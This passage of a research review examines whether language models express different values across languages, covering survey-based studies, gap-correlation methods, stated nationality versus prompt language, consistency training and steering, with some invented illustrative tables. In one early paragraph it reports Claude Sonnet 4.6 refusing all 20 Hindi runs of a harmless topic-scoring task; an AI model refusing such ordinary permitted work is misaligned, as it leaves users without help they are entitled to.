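These shifts are small, and with a correction for testing three models, Claude's would be borderline and Gemini's would not be significant. But they go in opposite directions, and a labelling bias that affects all replies in a language equally can't explain the 0.28-point gap between them. The same two models rated all the replies, so if these raters had read more individualism into Hindi or Russian text, both Claude's and Gemini's scores would have risen.

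Another way to avoid biased labels is to have the tested model give a number. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* had four models score topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive they are for society, 20 times in each of four languages. In Arabic, scores were generally lower for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher for religion. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech varied less between languages. Sonnet 4.6 gave almost everything 60 to 70, except in Hindi, where it refused all 20 times. A single translated prompt may have triggered these refusals, and they are weak evidence of how the model treats Hindi speakers who want feedback on a business plan.

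The Argument, a magazine, paid human translators to put 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, including some requests for advice, into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. GPT-4o and the other models tested mostly gave the same answers in every language. This is compatible with Anthropic's results, because a model can recommend the same thing in two languages but say it more warmly in one.

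Matched prompts can show that changing the language changes the reply, whereas Anthropic's study can't fully establish this because its users differ between languages. But ten dilemmas that a researcher chose because they divide cultures can't show how often users encounter such differences, and few people state their nationality at the end of a request for advice. Real conversations can show how often this happens, and they include behaviour nobody thought to test.

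A researcher could combine the two designs by taking real requests in Hindi and English, translating each into the other language and sending all the versions to Claude. Taking the requests from public collections of conversations would avoid the privacy problem. The table gives invented shares of replies that the labelling model classifies as warm.

| | Claude answers in Hindi | Claude answers in English |
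|---|---|---|
| Requests first written in Hindi | 55% | 45% |
| Requests first written in English | 50% | 40% |

An analysis of the original conversations would compare 55% with 40%. Of that 15-point gap, 5 points come from the requests, since Hindi speakers' requests get warmer replies in either language, and the other 10 come from the language. If the labelling model is biased by 6 points in Hindi, as in the earlier example, only about 4 of those 10 points reflect warmer replies from Claude.

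## Whether a difference matches the values of the people who speak the language

A real difference between languages may remain after careful measurement, such as Claude's replies scoring a few points warmer in Hindi. People often explain such differences by culture, saying that the model learned from text by Hindi speakers and so answers more as they would. If this is right, researchers should find that the model's answers differ most between languages on the questions where speakers of those languages disagree most, and in the same direction.

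### Comparing gaps instead of answers

For each item, the model's gap m is its average German answer minus its average English one. The human gap h is the same difference between two populations, for example Germans and Britons. The test is the correlation between the two gaps across items:

r = Σ(m − m̄)(h − h̄) / √(Σ(m − m̄)² × Σ(h − h̄)²),

where m̄ and h̄ are the average gaps. The table gives invented gaps for two models on a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

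| Statement | Human gap | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work is a duty towards society | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Adult children must care for sick parents | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Religion is important in life | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Most people can be trusted | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Divorce is acceptable | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.6 |

The gaps average 0.32 points in size for both models, so a study that measured only how much the answers change could not tell the models apart. Every column adds up to zero, so the correlation can be calculated without subtracting the means. It is 0.96/√(0.72 × 1.36) = 0.97 for Model A and exactly 0 for Model B. Model B is less accepting of divorce in German than in English, although the Germans in the example are more accepting of it than the Britons.

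A shift that all items share doesn't change the correlation. If milder German answer labels raised all of Model A's German answers by 0.3, r would still be 0.97. This is useful because tests of measurement invariance can't detect such a shift. But r also stays the same if all of Model A's gaps double or shrink to a tenth, so researchers should report the slope too. Here it is 0.96/1.36 = 0.71, so Model A's gaps are about 70% as large as the human ones. A real test also needs many more items. With only five, unrelated gaps give a correlation beyond ±0.88 one time in 20, while with 100 items the same share falls beyond about ±0.20.

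Many studies use a much weaker test, correlating a model's answers in each language with the values of that language's speakers instead of comparing the gaps between languages. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, found that the value profiles of the countries they studied mostly correlate with each other at 0.7 to 0.95. A model that gave identical answers in German and English could therefore correlate well with both German and British values.

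The Swiss referendum study, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, comes closest to the full test. German- and French-speaking cantons voted on the same 48 proposals, and the models read summaries from the official booklets that voters receive in their own language. A cultural explanation predicts that the gaps between the cantons and the gaps between the models' German and French answers will correlate positively, but the correlation was −0.23 (p = 0.11). The study had only about a 55% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, so a result near zero would have meant little, but the rough 95% confidence interval of −0.48 to 0.06 suggests that any positive correlation is very weak. However, GPT-5.4 and Claude answered nearly all the questions alike in both languages, so the models' gaps come mostly from weaker models with less stable answers.

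### Chinese and English

The best-known evidence for a cultural explanation is *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI*, by Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The study tested OpenAI's GPT and ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu. According to MIT Sloan (2025), answers in English consistently put more weight on independence and analytic thinking, which are common values in the United States, while answers in Chinese put more weight on relationships with others and on context, as is common in China.

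This is a match in direction on two broad contrasts, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so the argument depends on how consistently the effect appears across tasks and models. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, object that each of the original seven tasks had only 4 to 12 items. They wrote 30 to 60 new items per experiment and gave them in both languages to eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ERNIE 4.5. They found that language had negligible effects overall and concluded that the original pattern came from the particular tasks and models.

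Sun and Wang's own results are consistent with a smaller effect. Across four main experiments with eight models, language made a significant difference in 7 of the 32 pairings of model and experiment, when chance alone would produce one or two. GPT showed a significant difference in two experiments, while Gemini, Claude and Grok showed none. The replication also differs from the original in ways that could weaken an effect. Lu, Song and Zhang had not released their items, so Sun and Wang had to write their own, and they made the models justify every rating. In the experiment on whether behaviour comes from character or circumstances, they told the models to answer as "an average Chinese person" in both languages. This might be expected to remove a language effect, but three models still showed one. The evidence suggests that some models answer differently in Chinese on some tasks, but not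 that they generally answer as Chinese people do. Neither study compared the models' differences between languages with human differences item by item.

Other work on English and Chinese uses Hofstede's questionnaire, which scores countries on six dimensions of culture. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found few significant differences between individual models' English and Chinese scores. GPT and DeepSeek both differed on long-term orientation, GPT also on avoiding uncertainty, and DeepSeek also on acceptance of unequal power. The paper calls the lack of other differences potentially concerning, because the models may be giving everyone the same profile. That concern assumes a model should differ between languages, and the scores can't show whether it should. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) uses the same questionnaire and counts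 20 sets of answers from one model as the 20 respondents that Hofstede's manual requires.

### Movement towards the speakers

A broader test with recent models measures whether changing the language brings answers closer to those of its speakers. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to four models in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The reference population for each language was everyone who had answered the survey in it. They calculated

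movement = distance(English answer, people) − distance(new answer, people),

on a scale where the largest possible distance is 1. A positive number means the new language brought the model closer to its speakers.

| Model | Average change from the English answer | Movement towards speakers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | +0.012 |
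| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 |

The answers changed, but for three of the four models they ended up slightly further from the speakers' answers. This is partly because the study compares a single answer from the model with a distribution of human answers. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, a model that switches from "no" to "yes" has changed by the maximum of 1 but moved only 0.2 closer (from 0.6 to 0.4). The measure can still detect a better match. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked the models to predict how someone from a named country would answer, GPT-5.4 moved 0.073 closer and Gemini 0.075. These models evidently have some information about national differences that a change of language alone doesn't bring out. The number of responses works out to one per question and condition, so some of the change in the table may be random.

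Rystrøm and colleagues tested whether models that are better at a language also match its speakers' values more closely. The study covered three OpenAI models and three of Google's Gemma models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. The researchers asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and counted how many of the imagined people were in favour. They correlated these shares with the real shares from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, and the highest correlations were only about 0.4.

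Among the Gemma models, those that scored better on language tests matched speakers' values more closely in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this held only in English. There was no clear relationship in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the more capable models matched less well. Each family had only three models, so these trends could easily change with more models, and the models tested are now old. A model's consistency was a stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.62, meaning that a model scoring 0.1 higher on consistency, where 1 is perfect, had a correlation with people's values about 0.06 higher. Some apparent gains in cultural fit may therefore be gains in consistency.

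In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to Americans than to the Dutch. In Danish, three were closer to Americans than to Danes, while in Portuguese none favoured American values. If a US bias came only from the developers or their training methods, it should have appeared in Portuguese too.

### Pluralism or homogenization

If a model's answers don't match the values of each language's speakers, they may be converging on one set of values. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) examined this in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, whether 13 actions are ever justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They used the official wording from the two big value surveys in every language used for their interviews, with ten runs each. For countries with several languages, they took a weighted average, which for Switzerland was 70%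 German, 25% French and 5% Italian.

They then measured how far apart each pair of countries was, once in people's answers and once in the model's. Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries were generally closer to the rest of the world in the model's answers than in people's. Countries within each of the two groups tended to be slightly farther apart in the model's answers, unless they shared a language. The model's answers correlated best with people's in English-speaking and Western European countries.

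The convergence depended on the subject. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers stayed near the WEIRD range in all languages. The results section describes these answers as more restrictive than opinion in other countries, but the discussion implies the opposite, since WEIRD populations are more accepting. On bribery, tax evasion and similar offences, the model was stricter than people almost everywhere. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's do, but that result is based on one item, and the model may have interpreted "political violence" differently in different languages.

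The study's design causes some of the convergence. In twelve places in Latin America, from Argentina to Venezuela, all the interviews were in Spanish, as were 95% of those in Spain. The model's answers are therefore the same for Mexico as for Argentina and nearly the same for Spain, whatever values it expresses. Sending only the language doesn't test whether the model would distinguish between these countries if it knew where the user was. The distances also ignore direction. Models A and B in the first table have the same distance between German and English, although only Model A's gaps resemble the human ones. Vicario and colleagues show that the model doesn't reproduce the pattern of distances between countries, but comparing signed gaps would help explain why.

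### How close a model is to a country, and to whom in it

Much of the discussion of whose values models express is about their answers in a single language. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4's English answers with the averages of 90 countries in the World Values Survey. The study used 55 items on which countries disagree strongly, and got usable answers to 52. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). Britain followed at 0.82, the United States came 14th at 0.77, and Libya was last at 0.28.

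So English prompts didn't produce a specifically American or British profile. The order near the top is uncertain, because the confidence intervals for Germany (0.77 to 0.92) and the United States (0.63 to 0.86) overlap. If Claude gave the same answers in German, it would also match Germany at 0.86 in that language, and someone might mistake this for adaptation to German culture even though its answers hadn't changed from English.

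Pourdavood also reports that on most items Claude's answer was more extreme than any country's average, and describes these as positions that no human population holds. This is a harsh comparison because an average reaches 10 only if everybody answers 10. One Swede who answers 10, meaning that divorce is always justifiable, would also be more extreme than every country's average. Claude may well be unusually liberal on these items, but many individual people share its answers.

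Wightman and colleagues compared models with individuals instead. They asked ten models value questions from the European Social Survey in English and calculated how close each model's answers were to those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. A person's country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in closeness, depending on the model. Fifteen social traits, including education, income, occupation and religion, explained about as much or less. Country and traits together explained 28% to 43%, so more than half the variation was between people from the same country with similar traits.

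Country and social traits have partly separate effects on how closely the models match people's values. The models were closer to Swedes than to Bulgarians, and this hardly changed when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the countries to have the same mix of social traits. Within the whole sample, the models were closer to people with more education and money, and closer to Protestants than to Muslims. How much country explained also depended on the questions. It explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models on the survey's 21 value portraits. A model can also score high without agreeing with people, because an answer in the middle of the scale is never more than half the scale away from anyone's. Claude Opus 4.7, which scored highest overall at 0.745 out of 1, tended to choose the middle.

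### Which people count as the speakers

The gap-matching test requires choosing a population to represent each language, and that choice can reverse the result. On the item about work as a duty, German speakers agree more than Britons by 14 percentage points but less than Nigerians by 16. A model that agrees more in German than in English therefore passes on this item if Britons represent English speakers and fails if Nigerians do.

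Researchers have dealt with this in several ways. Wedgwood and colleagues pooled everyone who answered the survey in a language. Rystrøm and colleagues compared their models with single countries, with all speakers of the language and with the whole world. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* uses one set of English-language ratings of moral violations for every language, and states that the resulting correlations don't measure how well a language's culture is represented. The Swiss study avoids part of the problem by comparing language regions within one country, where the laws and the proposals are the same. The right population for judging a chatbot would be the people who write to it in that language, who are probably younger and better educated than the average speaker. None of these studies uses quite that population.

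Even when a model is compared with the right population, the average answer can hide disagreement within it. If half a country answers 1 and half answers 5, the average is 3, and a model that answers "neither agree nor disagree" matches that average but nobody's actual view. Wightman and colleagues describe a dispute among survey researchers about how much countries matter. Fischer and Schwartz (2011) argued that values vary much more within countries than between them. Akaliyski and colleagues (2021) replied that people do organise themselves around nations, and that this effect is stronger than that of demographic differences or globally shared religions. Both can be true, since small differences between national averages may be consistent and important. But a test that compares a model with national averages can only show how well it matches those averages.

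### Representation and stereotype

A model can match a population's values because its training text contains either the speakers' own views or other people's views of them. Religion comes up often in English writing about India. A model could learn from that writing to associate Hindi with religiosity, and give more religious answers in Hindi without having learned anything from Hindi speakers.

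The two are easier to tell apart on less familiar subjects. When Wedgwood and colleagues had four models predict the answers of people from named countries, all four did best on religion. GPT-5.4 also put the countries in roughly the right order there, with the Arabic-speaking ones well above the world average. It did much worse on trust in institutions. It overestimated trust in India, missed the unusually high trust that people report in China, and predicted average trust in several low-trust countries. It also expected people in Argentina and Colombia to be more optimistic about science than the world average, but they are less optimistic. Wedgwood and colleagues describe the models as retrieving a coarse cultural schema. These prompts named a country, so the results don't isolate the effect of language, but a gap-matching study could check for the same signs. A correlation that depends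 on religion and disappears on other subjects is a warning sign, and so is a slope well above 1, because stereotypes exaggerate. If all of Model A's gaps doubled, its correlation would still be 0.97, but its slope would be 1.41.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give a more general reason to test many subjects. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, they examined the common assumption that a model which matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others, and their results led them to warn of significant limitations in survey-based evaluations. A model that matches a culture on five questions about family life may not match it on politics.

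A model's answers may also match survey results because the model has memorized those results. The results of the World Values Survey have been online for years. Models have probably been trained on its questions and published findings, which is partly why Wightman and colleagues chose the European Social Survey instead. Asking people and models new questions at the same time would rule out this explanation.

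A model's answers can also match a population's values without any cultural knowledge. Suppose a model's English answer on homosexuality is 10 out of 10, while the averages of all the populations lie between 2 and 8. If the model is less certain in another language and its answer drifts to 8, it moves closer to all of them. Across a set of divisive items, this drift could produce a positive correlation with almost any conservative country. Researchers can check for this by also comparing the model's gap with populations that don't speak the language. Its Hindi–English gap should resemble the difference between Indians and Britons more closely than the difference between Poles and Britons or between Egyptians and Britons. If it resembles all three equally, the model has probably just become less liberal or less certain outside English.

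### What a match or a mismatch establishes

Part of a match may also be due to survey wording. Vicario and colleagues gave the model the official wording that people had answered, which seems the fairest comparison. But if the German version of an item is milder than the English one, both Germans and the model may agree with it more readily. Several such items would produce correlated gaps even if Germans, Britons and the model had the same values throughout. Giving the model a second, independent translation would prevent this shared effect. Tests of measurement invariance can flag some of these items, though many human surveys fail those tests, and bilingual people may answer differently in each language. The human gap therefore isn't a pure measure of values.

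There is good evidence for a cultural explanation if a difference matches the speakers' values on many subjects, still matches with a second translation, and matches those speakers better than other populations. Other explanations can't easily account for all three. None of the studies here has found such a match when only the language was changed.

A poor match is harder to interpret, because noise lowers any correlation. If a fraction R of the variance in each set of gaps is real and the rest is noise, the expected correlation is

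observed r = true r × √(R_model × R_people).

With R_model = 0.4 and R_people = 0.8, a perfect match produces a correlation of only 0.57. Gaps are especially noisy because each is the difference between two uncertain averages. The way researchers read the answers can also lower the correlation. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, the models' ranking of moral violations correlated with human ratings at 0.63 when they answered in free sentences, whether the question was phrased positively or negatively. When the researchers read the answer from preset tokens instead, rephrasing the question negatively reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.25. A low correlation may also come from a bad translation, the wrong reference population or a model that barely understands the language. Each of these has its own check, but researchers can't tell from the correlation which one to try.

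An answer can be inappropriate even when the correlation is high. Suppose most people in a country believe that men have more right to a scarce job than women, and a model gives the same answer in their language but not in English. The model's gap then matches the human gap on that item. But a woman there who asks the model in that language whether to apply for a job that a man also wants may get worse advice than she would in English.

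## When the language of the prompt overrides what the user has said

A researcher who compares a model with the speakers of a language has to decide who those speakers are, unless the user has already said where they come from. In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) give the example of a British user who asks a model an open question about literature and gets the answer Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. They call this difference a failure to follow instructions, because the user is British in both conversations.

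### Keeping the user the same

Resck and colleagues write a model's answer as M(u, x, l), where u is the user's stated identity, x is the question and l is the language. The model is inconsistent if there are two languages for which

M(u, x, l₁) ≠ M(u, x, l₂),

where ≠ means that the answers differ in meaning and not only in wording.

This test doesn't require knowing the right answer. We can't infer from a user's British nationality what they should do about elderly parents, but advice that suits them in English should normally suit them in Spanish too. The exception is when the choice of language gives the model new information. A British user who asks in Spanish which novel to read next may be learning Spanish, so Cervantes is a reasonable suggestion. A difference can also come from a poor translation or an unstable answer, so the earlier checks are still necessary.

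### Language against nationality

Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025), in *Navigating the Political Compass*, varied language and nationality separately. They gave the Political Compass test to 15 models, using the 50 most populous countries and their 33 official languages. They assigned a nationality by beginning the question with a phrase such as "As an Italian citizen". For each model, they calculated the average position on the economic and social axes and how far individual results lay from it.

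| What varied | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Nationality, with English prompts | 1.24 |
| Language, with no nationality | 3.15 |
| Both | 3.00 |

Changing the language moved the models about two and a half times as far as changing the nationality. The last row is the most relevant to a user who has stated an identity. Adding the country's language to the nationality raised the distance from 1.24 to 3.00, though it should have made little difference if the models had relied mainly on the nationality. In paired tests, switching from English to the country's language with the nationality fixed changed the scores significantly in 19 of 30 comparisons (15 models on two axes), while adding a nationality with the language fixed did so in 11.

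Some of the language effect is probably measurement error. Helwe and colleagues translated the items with Google Translate, and they suspect the translation may be why every model answered "strongly disagree" to every item in Thai. Models completed the test in only 14 to 28 of the 33 languages. Their average position was closer to the centre when the language varied, as one would expect if they answered more erratically in languages they handle badly. The study didn't check how much real Italians and Indonesians differ on these statements, so a small effect of nationality isn't necessarily a fault.

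In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that asking for a particular cultural perspective brought models' answers closer to people's answers than switching the language did, and that doing both worked no better than asking for the perspective in English. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that the models resembled American respondents, but less so when they answered in Chinese or when the prompt told them they were from China. Both cues can therefore help, although *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* reports that naming a country often shifted answers substantially without always bringing them closer to those of that country's people.

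Prompting a model in a language and asking it to answer as a native speaker of that language can lead to different advice. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions from an online forum about friends, family, relationships and work. For each of 12 other languages, the models answered once in that language and once in English as a "native speaker" of it. One question was about a boyfriend who responds to any criticism by saying he didn't mean it. In Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested a reply that explained the hurt and hoped he wouldn't take it as an attack. As a Korean speaker writing in English, it suggested telling him to take responsibility. When the models had to choose between confronting someone, withdrawing and redirecting the conflict, they chose confrontation more often and redirection less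 often with the persona than when answering in the other language.

Won and Hu didn't ask speakers of these languages which advice they preferred, so we can't treat either version as the authentic one. They also translated their questions with a fairly small model, while the persona prompts needed no translation. Still, the result is a reason not to use an English-language persona to predict what Korean users will read.

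### When a stated country is enough

Stating a country often works very well for questions about local facts. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The model had the information but didn't use it when language was the only cue.

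They measured this gap in seven models with questions in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Each question had one American answer and one local answer. For Turkish, the gap is

P(local answer | "I live in Turkey" + English question) − P(local answer | Turkish question).

It was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 for one model in Bengali. Its size depends heavily on the kind of question, as these results for Gemma 2 9B show.

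| Questions about | Local answer, language alone | Local answer, country stated |
|---|---|---|
| The user's likely city | 43% | 100% |
| The user's likely name | 61% | 91% |
| Food, traditions and laws | 56% | 79% |
| Culture, from an existing test | 75% | 86% |

Someone who says "I live in Turkey" almost certainly lives in Istanbul rather than Chicago, so the first row mostly tests reading comprehension. The gap on the existing test of cultural knowledge is only 11 points. Nationality hardly determines people's answers to Helwe and colleagues' statements, such as whether an Italian thinks the rich pay too much tax, which may explain why it had such a weak effect in that study.

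These results also limit how broadly we can say that language overrides identity. When a user wrote in English but said they were in Turkey, the models mostly followed the stated country. English may be an unusually weak cue, because people everywhere use it. Veselovsky and colleagues didn't test someone who lives in Turkey and writes in Russian, which would be a harder case.

Stating the country has a drawback in longer texts. The researchers asked models for recipes, stories and invented holidays, 30 times per prompt, with and without a sentence about where the user lived. The texts were more alike when the country was stated. For Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4o judged the Turkish texts more stereotyped in about 22% of comparisons when the prompt named the country, and in under 1% when it didn't. GPT-4o also tended to judge the texts with a stated country more faithful to the culture, so naming the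 country added both local detail and cliché. Both ratings come from GPT-4o, not from people in Turkey.

### Measuring agreement

Resck and colleagues built a larger test from BLEnD, a collection of questions about everyday life in different countries. They paired eight languages with one country each: English (United States), Spanish (Mexico), Chinese (China), Arabic (Algeria), Indonesian (Indonesia), Korean (South Korea), Greek (Greece) and Persian (Iran). They used GPT-5.2 to remove the country from each question, so "What is the most popular sport in Mexico?" became "What is the most popular sport?" The data still linked each answer option to a country, such as football to Mexico and baseball to the United States. The test had 391 multiple-choice items, made from 79 questions with varying answer options.

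Simply counting matching answers would reward a model that always chose option A. The researchers therefore used Fleiss's kappa, a statistic for agreement between several raters, and treated the languages as the raters. It is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the share of language pairs that agree and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here is an invented example with three languages.

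| Question | English | Spanish | Korean | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | B | B | C | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | C | C | C | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | A | B | invalid | 0 of 3 |

Seven of the 12 pairs agree, so Pₒ = 0.583. Of the 12 answers, 4 are A, 3 are B, 4 are C and 1 is invalid. Chance agreement is therefore (4² + 3² + 4² + 1²)/12² = 0.292, and κ = (0.583 − 0.292)/(1 − 0.292) = 0.41.

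Models sometimes reply with something that isn't one of the options, as in question 4. Dropping that question would raise κ to 0.65, so the model would look more consistent because it had failed to give a valid answer. Resck and colleagues instead treat each invalid answer as its own category, which can't match any other answer.

### Training towards the most common answer

To raise agreement, Resck and colleagues put 1,394 training questions to each model in all eight languages, without stating a nationality. The answer given in the most languages became the target, provided it was given in at least two and there was no tie. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the target in every language. Where the model had given a different answer, the training made that answer less likely, and where it had already given the target, the training made another option,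 picked at random, less likely. They left out some questions to spread the corrections more evenly across languages.

The table shows κ for three open models released in 2024. For the last two columns, the prompt gave the model a nationality and told it to answer according to that country's norms. The figures are averages over eight nationalities.

| Model | No nationality, before | No nationality, after | Nationality stated, before | Nationality stated, after |
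|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.324 | 0.409 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.409 | 0.484 | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.581 | 0.658 | 0.618 | 0.664 |

Before training, stating a nationality raised agreement by only 0.015 to 0.037. Even Gemma, with a nationality stated, gave the same answer in all eight languages to only 39% of the questions before training and 46% after. A model that knew the local answers and followed the instruction would do so for close to 100%.

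A model's answers can disagree across languages even when the language hasn't overridden the user's stated nationality. A model that doesn't know what Algerian children eat may guess differently in each language. Agreement was lower in languages with less training text, which fits this explanation. The answer options may also differ slightly between languages, since a check of 240 translated items found small discrepancies in about 7%.

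The improvement extends beyond multiple choice. When the models answered the test questions in their own words, κ without a stated nationality rose from 0.069 to 0.079 for Qwen, from 0.111 to 0.140 for Llama and from 0.237 to 0.283 for Gemma. These values are lower than those for multiple choice partly because two free answers rarely match by chance, and partly because the scoring counts some differently worded answers as disagreements.

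### Agreeing on the wrong answer

A model can give the same answer in every language and still ignore what the user has said. Suppose a user from Mexico asks three hypothetical models which sport is most popular.

| | English | Spanish | Korean | Agrees across languages | Follows the stated identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Mexican answer | Mexican answer | Mexican answer | Yes | Yes |
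| Model B | US answer | US answer | US answer | Yes | No |
| Model C | US answer | Mexican answer | US answer | No | Only in Spanish |

Model B gives the same wrong answer every time. Training Model C towards its most common answer would remove its only correct answer and make it behave like Model B.

Resck and colleagues therefore also measured how often answers matched the stated nationality and how well the models answered BLEnD questions that name a country.

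| Model | Matches stated nationality, before → after | Correct when the question names the country, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 42.4% → 43.2% | 62.7% → 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.9% → 43.1% | 69.8% → 62.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 58.4% → 55.9% | 72.7% → 71.1% |

The training made the models' answers more consistent across languages, but it didn't make them follow the user's nationality more often, and Llama followed it noticeably less. For Llama, a gentler version that gives more weight to the languages in which the model is confident recovered most of the loss, with 48.2% in the first column and 67.9% in the second, still slightly below the original model. For the British user in the opening example, this training may well lead the model to name the same writer in both languages, but it does little to ensure that the model names Shakespeare.

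The researchers also checked whether the training favoured one country. The target answers were up to 4.1 percentage points more American than the models' own, but after training no country's share of the answers had changed by more than 1.2 points. This is reassuring about American dominance, but country totals can't show whether local variation survived. Suppose that, for each of two questions, a model used to give the Greek answer in Greek and the Korean answer in Korean. If it now gives the Greek answer to the first question and the Korean answer to the second, whichever language it is asked in, each country's total is unchanged, but the model no longer adapts to the language.

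Resck and colleagues accept that adapting to the language is often appropriate when nobody has stated an identity, and they recommend this kind of training only where a stated identity defines the expected culture. But their training questions stated no identity, and in all three models agreement rose more without a stated nationality than with one. The method therefore also changes answers in cases where they don't recommend using it.

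### Where in the model the language takes over

A model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can convert the internal state after each layer into a provisional answer. Resck and colleagues did this for all three models and recorded which country each answer belonged to. In the later layers, the models increasingly chose the answer of the country associated with the prompt's language, such as Indonesia for Indonesian. In Llama, which has 32 layers, this happened around layers 22 to 25, where agreement between languages also rose sharply.

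Provisional answers from early layers are often close to guesses, so a country's share could rise in later layers simply because the model has started to answer properly. To check this, the researchers compared prompts in different languages. In Llama, every country's share except Algeria's rose fastest when the prompt was in that country's language. In Qwen and Gemma, the expected language ranked first or second for six of the eight countries. This supports the researchers' view that the prompt's language shifts answers towards a country. But these prompts contained only a question and its options, so the results don't show what happens when a stated nationality conflicts with the prompt's language.

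Veselovsky and colleagues copied the internal state from a Russian prompt into an English one, layer by layer, to see at which layers the English prompt produced the Russian answer. They repeated this with prompts that did and didn't state a country. In Gemma 2 9B, the effects of language and of a stated country both peaked at layer 23 and faded by layer 30, but the effect of language was weaker. If the two cues act in the same place, a method that suppresses the influence of language could also weaken the influence of what the user has said. Llama's results after training are consistent with that, though they don't prove it.

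### Steering the model while it runs

Steering changes a model's output without retraining by adding a fixed vector, a list of numbers, to the model's internal state as it generates text. Veselovsky and colleagues made vectors by subtracting the average state for prompts without a stated country from the average for prompts with one. In Gemma 2 9B, vectors from translated prompts raised the share of local answers from 43% to 80% on questions about cities, but only from 75% to 77% on the existing culture test. The steered texts were more varied than texts from prompts with a stated country, and they were less stereotyped except in French.

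The vectors were not very precise. When the researchers asked in English for a traditional dance, the Turkish vector produced the dabke, which the model's answer described as a dance from the Levant. The vector for Bangladesh produced Bharatanatyam, from southern India. Resck and colleagues also tried steering by nationality and found almost no change in average agreement. The steered answers matched the intended country only 29% to 32% of the time, compared with 42% to 58% when they told the model the nationality.

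Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, use steering to bring political answers in all languages closer to neutral. They first rotate the model's internal states for each language to line up with the English ones. Then they subtract a shared direction that separates politically slanted states from neutral ones, subtracting more when the model is confident. They tested this on two models with about 7 billion parameters, using the Political Compass statements from Helwe and colleagues. They describe the translations as human, but Helwe and colleagues used Google Translate.

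On a scale from −10 to 10, the average score fell from 2.62 to 0.90 in Zulu, and rose from −2.49 to −0.78 in Portuguese and from −1.10 to −0.37 in English. In nearly every language the score shrank to roughly a third of its original size, so the gaps between languages did too. The gap between Zulu and Portuguese, for instance, went from 5.11 to 1.69. The averages seem to have moved toward zero by a similar proportion, which doesn't show that the model has started to treat the languages alike.

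The method shrinks any difference, whether it comes from a mistranslated statement, weak Zulu or a view the user asked the model to represent. Nadeem and colleagues didn't state a user's identity or compare the answers with those of any population, so their results can't show how much appropriate variation the method removes. They acknowledge that using English as the reference may leave an English-centred bias.

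An average over the whole questionnaire can also hide differences between topics. *Clash of Languages* measured where models' supposedly neutral texts fell between their own arguments for and against 14 political topics. The interaction between language and topic accounted for 6.4% of the variation, while a constant lean for each language accounted for 1.0%. If a language shifts a model one way on democracy and the other way on gender, a single correction for that language won't fix both.

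### Putting the identity into the training

Other training methods have a similar limitation when applied to values. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes one reward for answers that are likely in English and another for answers common across all languages. In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) improved agreement across 26 languages with a method that also discourages large changes to the model's original behaviour. These methods make sense for arithmetic, where the answer is the same in every language, but with "What is the most popular sport?" they would push the model towards one answer for everybody. Even the effects of ordinary preference training in English can carry over to other languages, as Weeber and colleagues found with political opinions.

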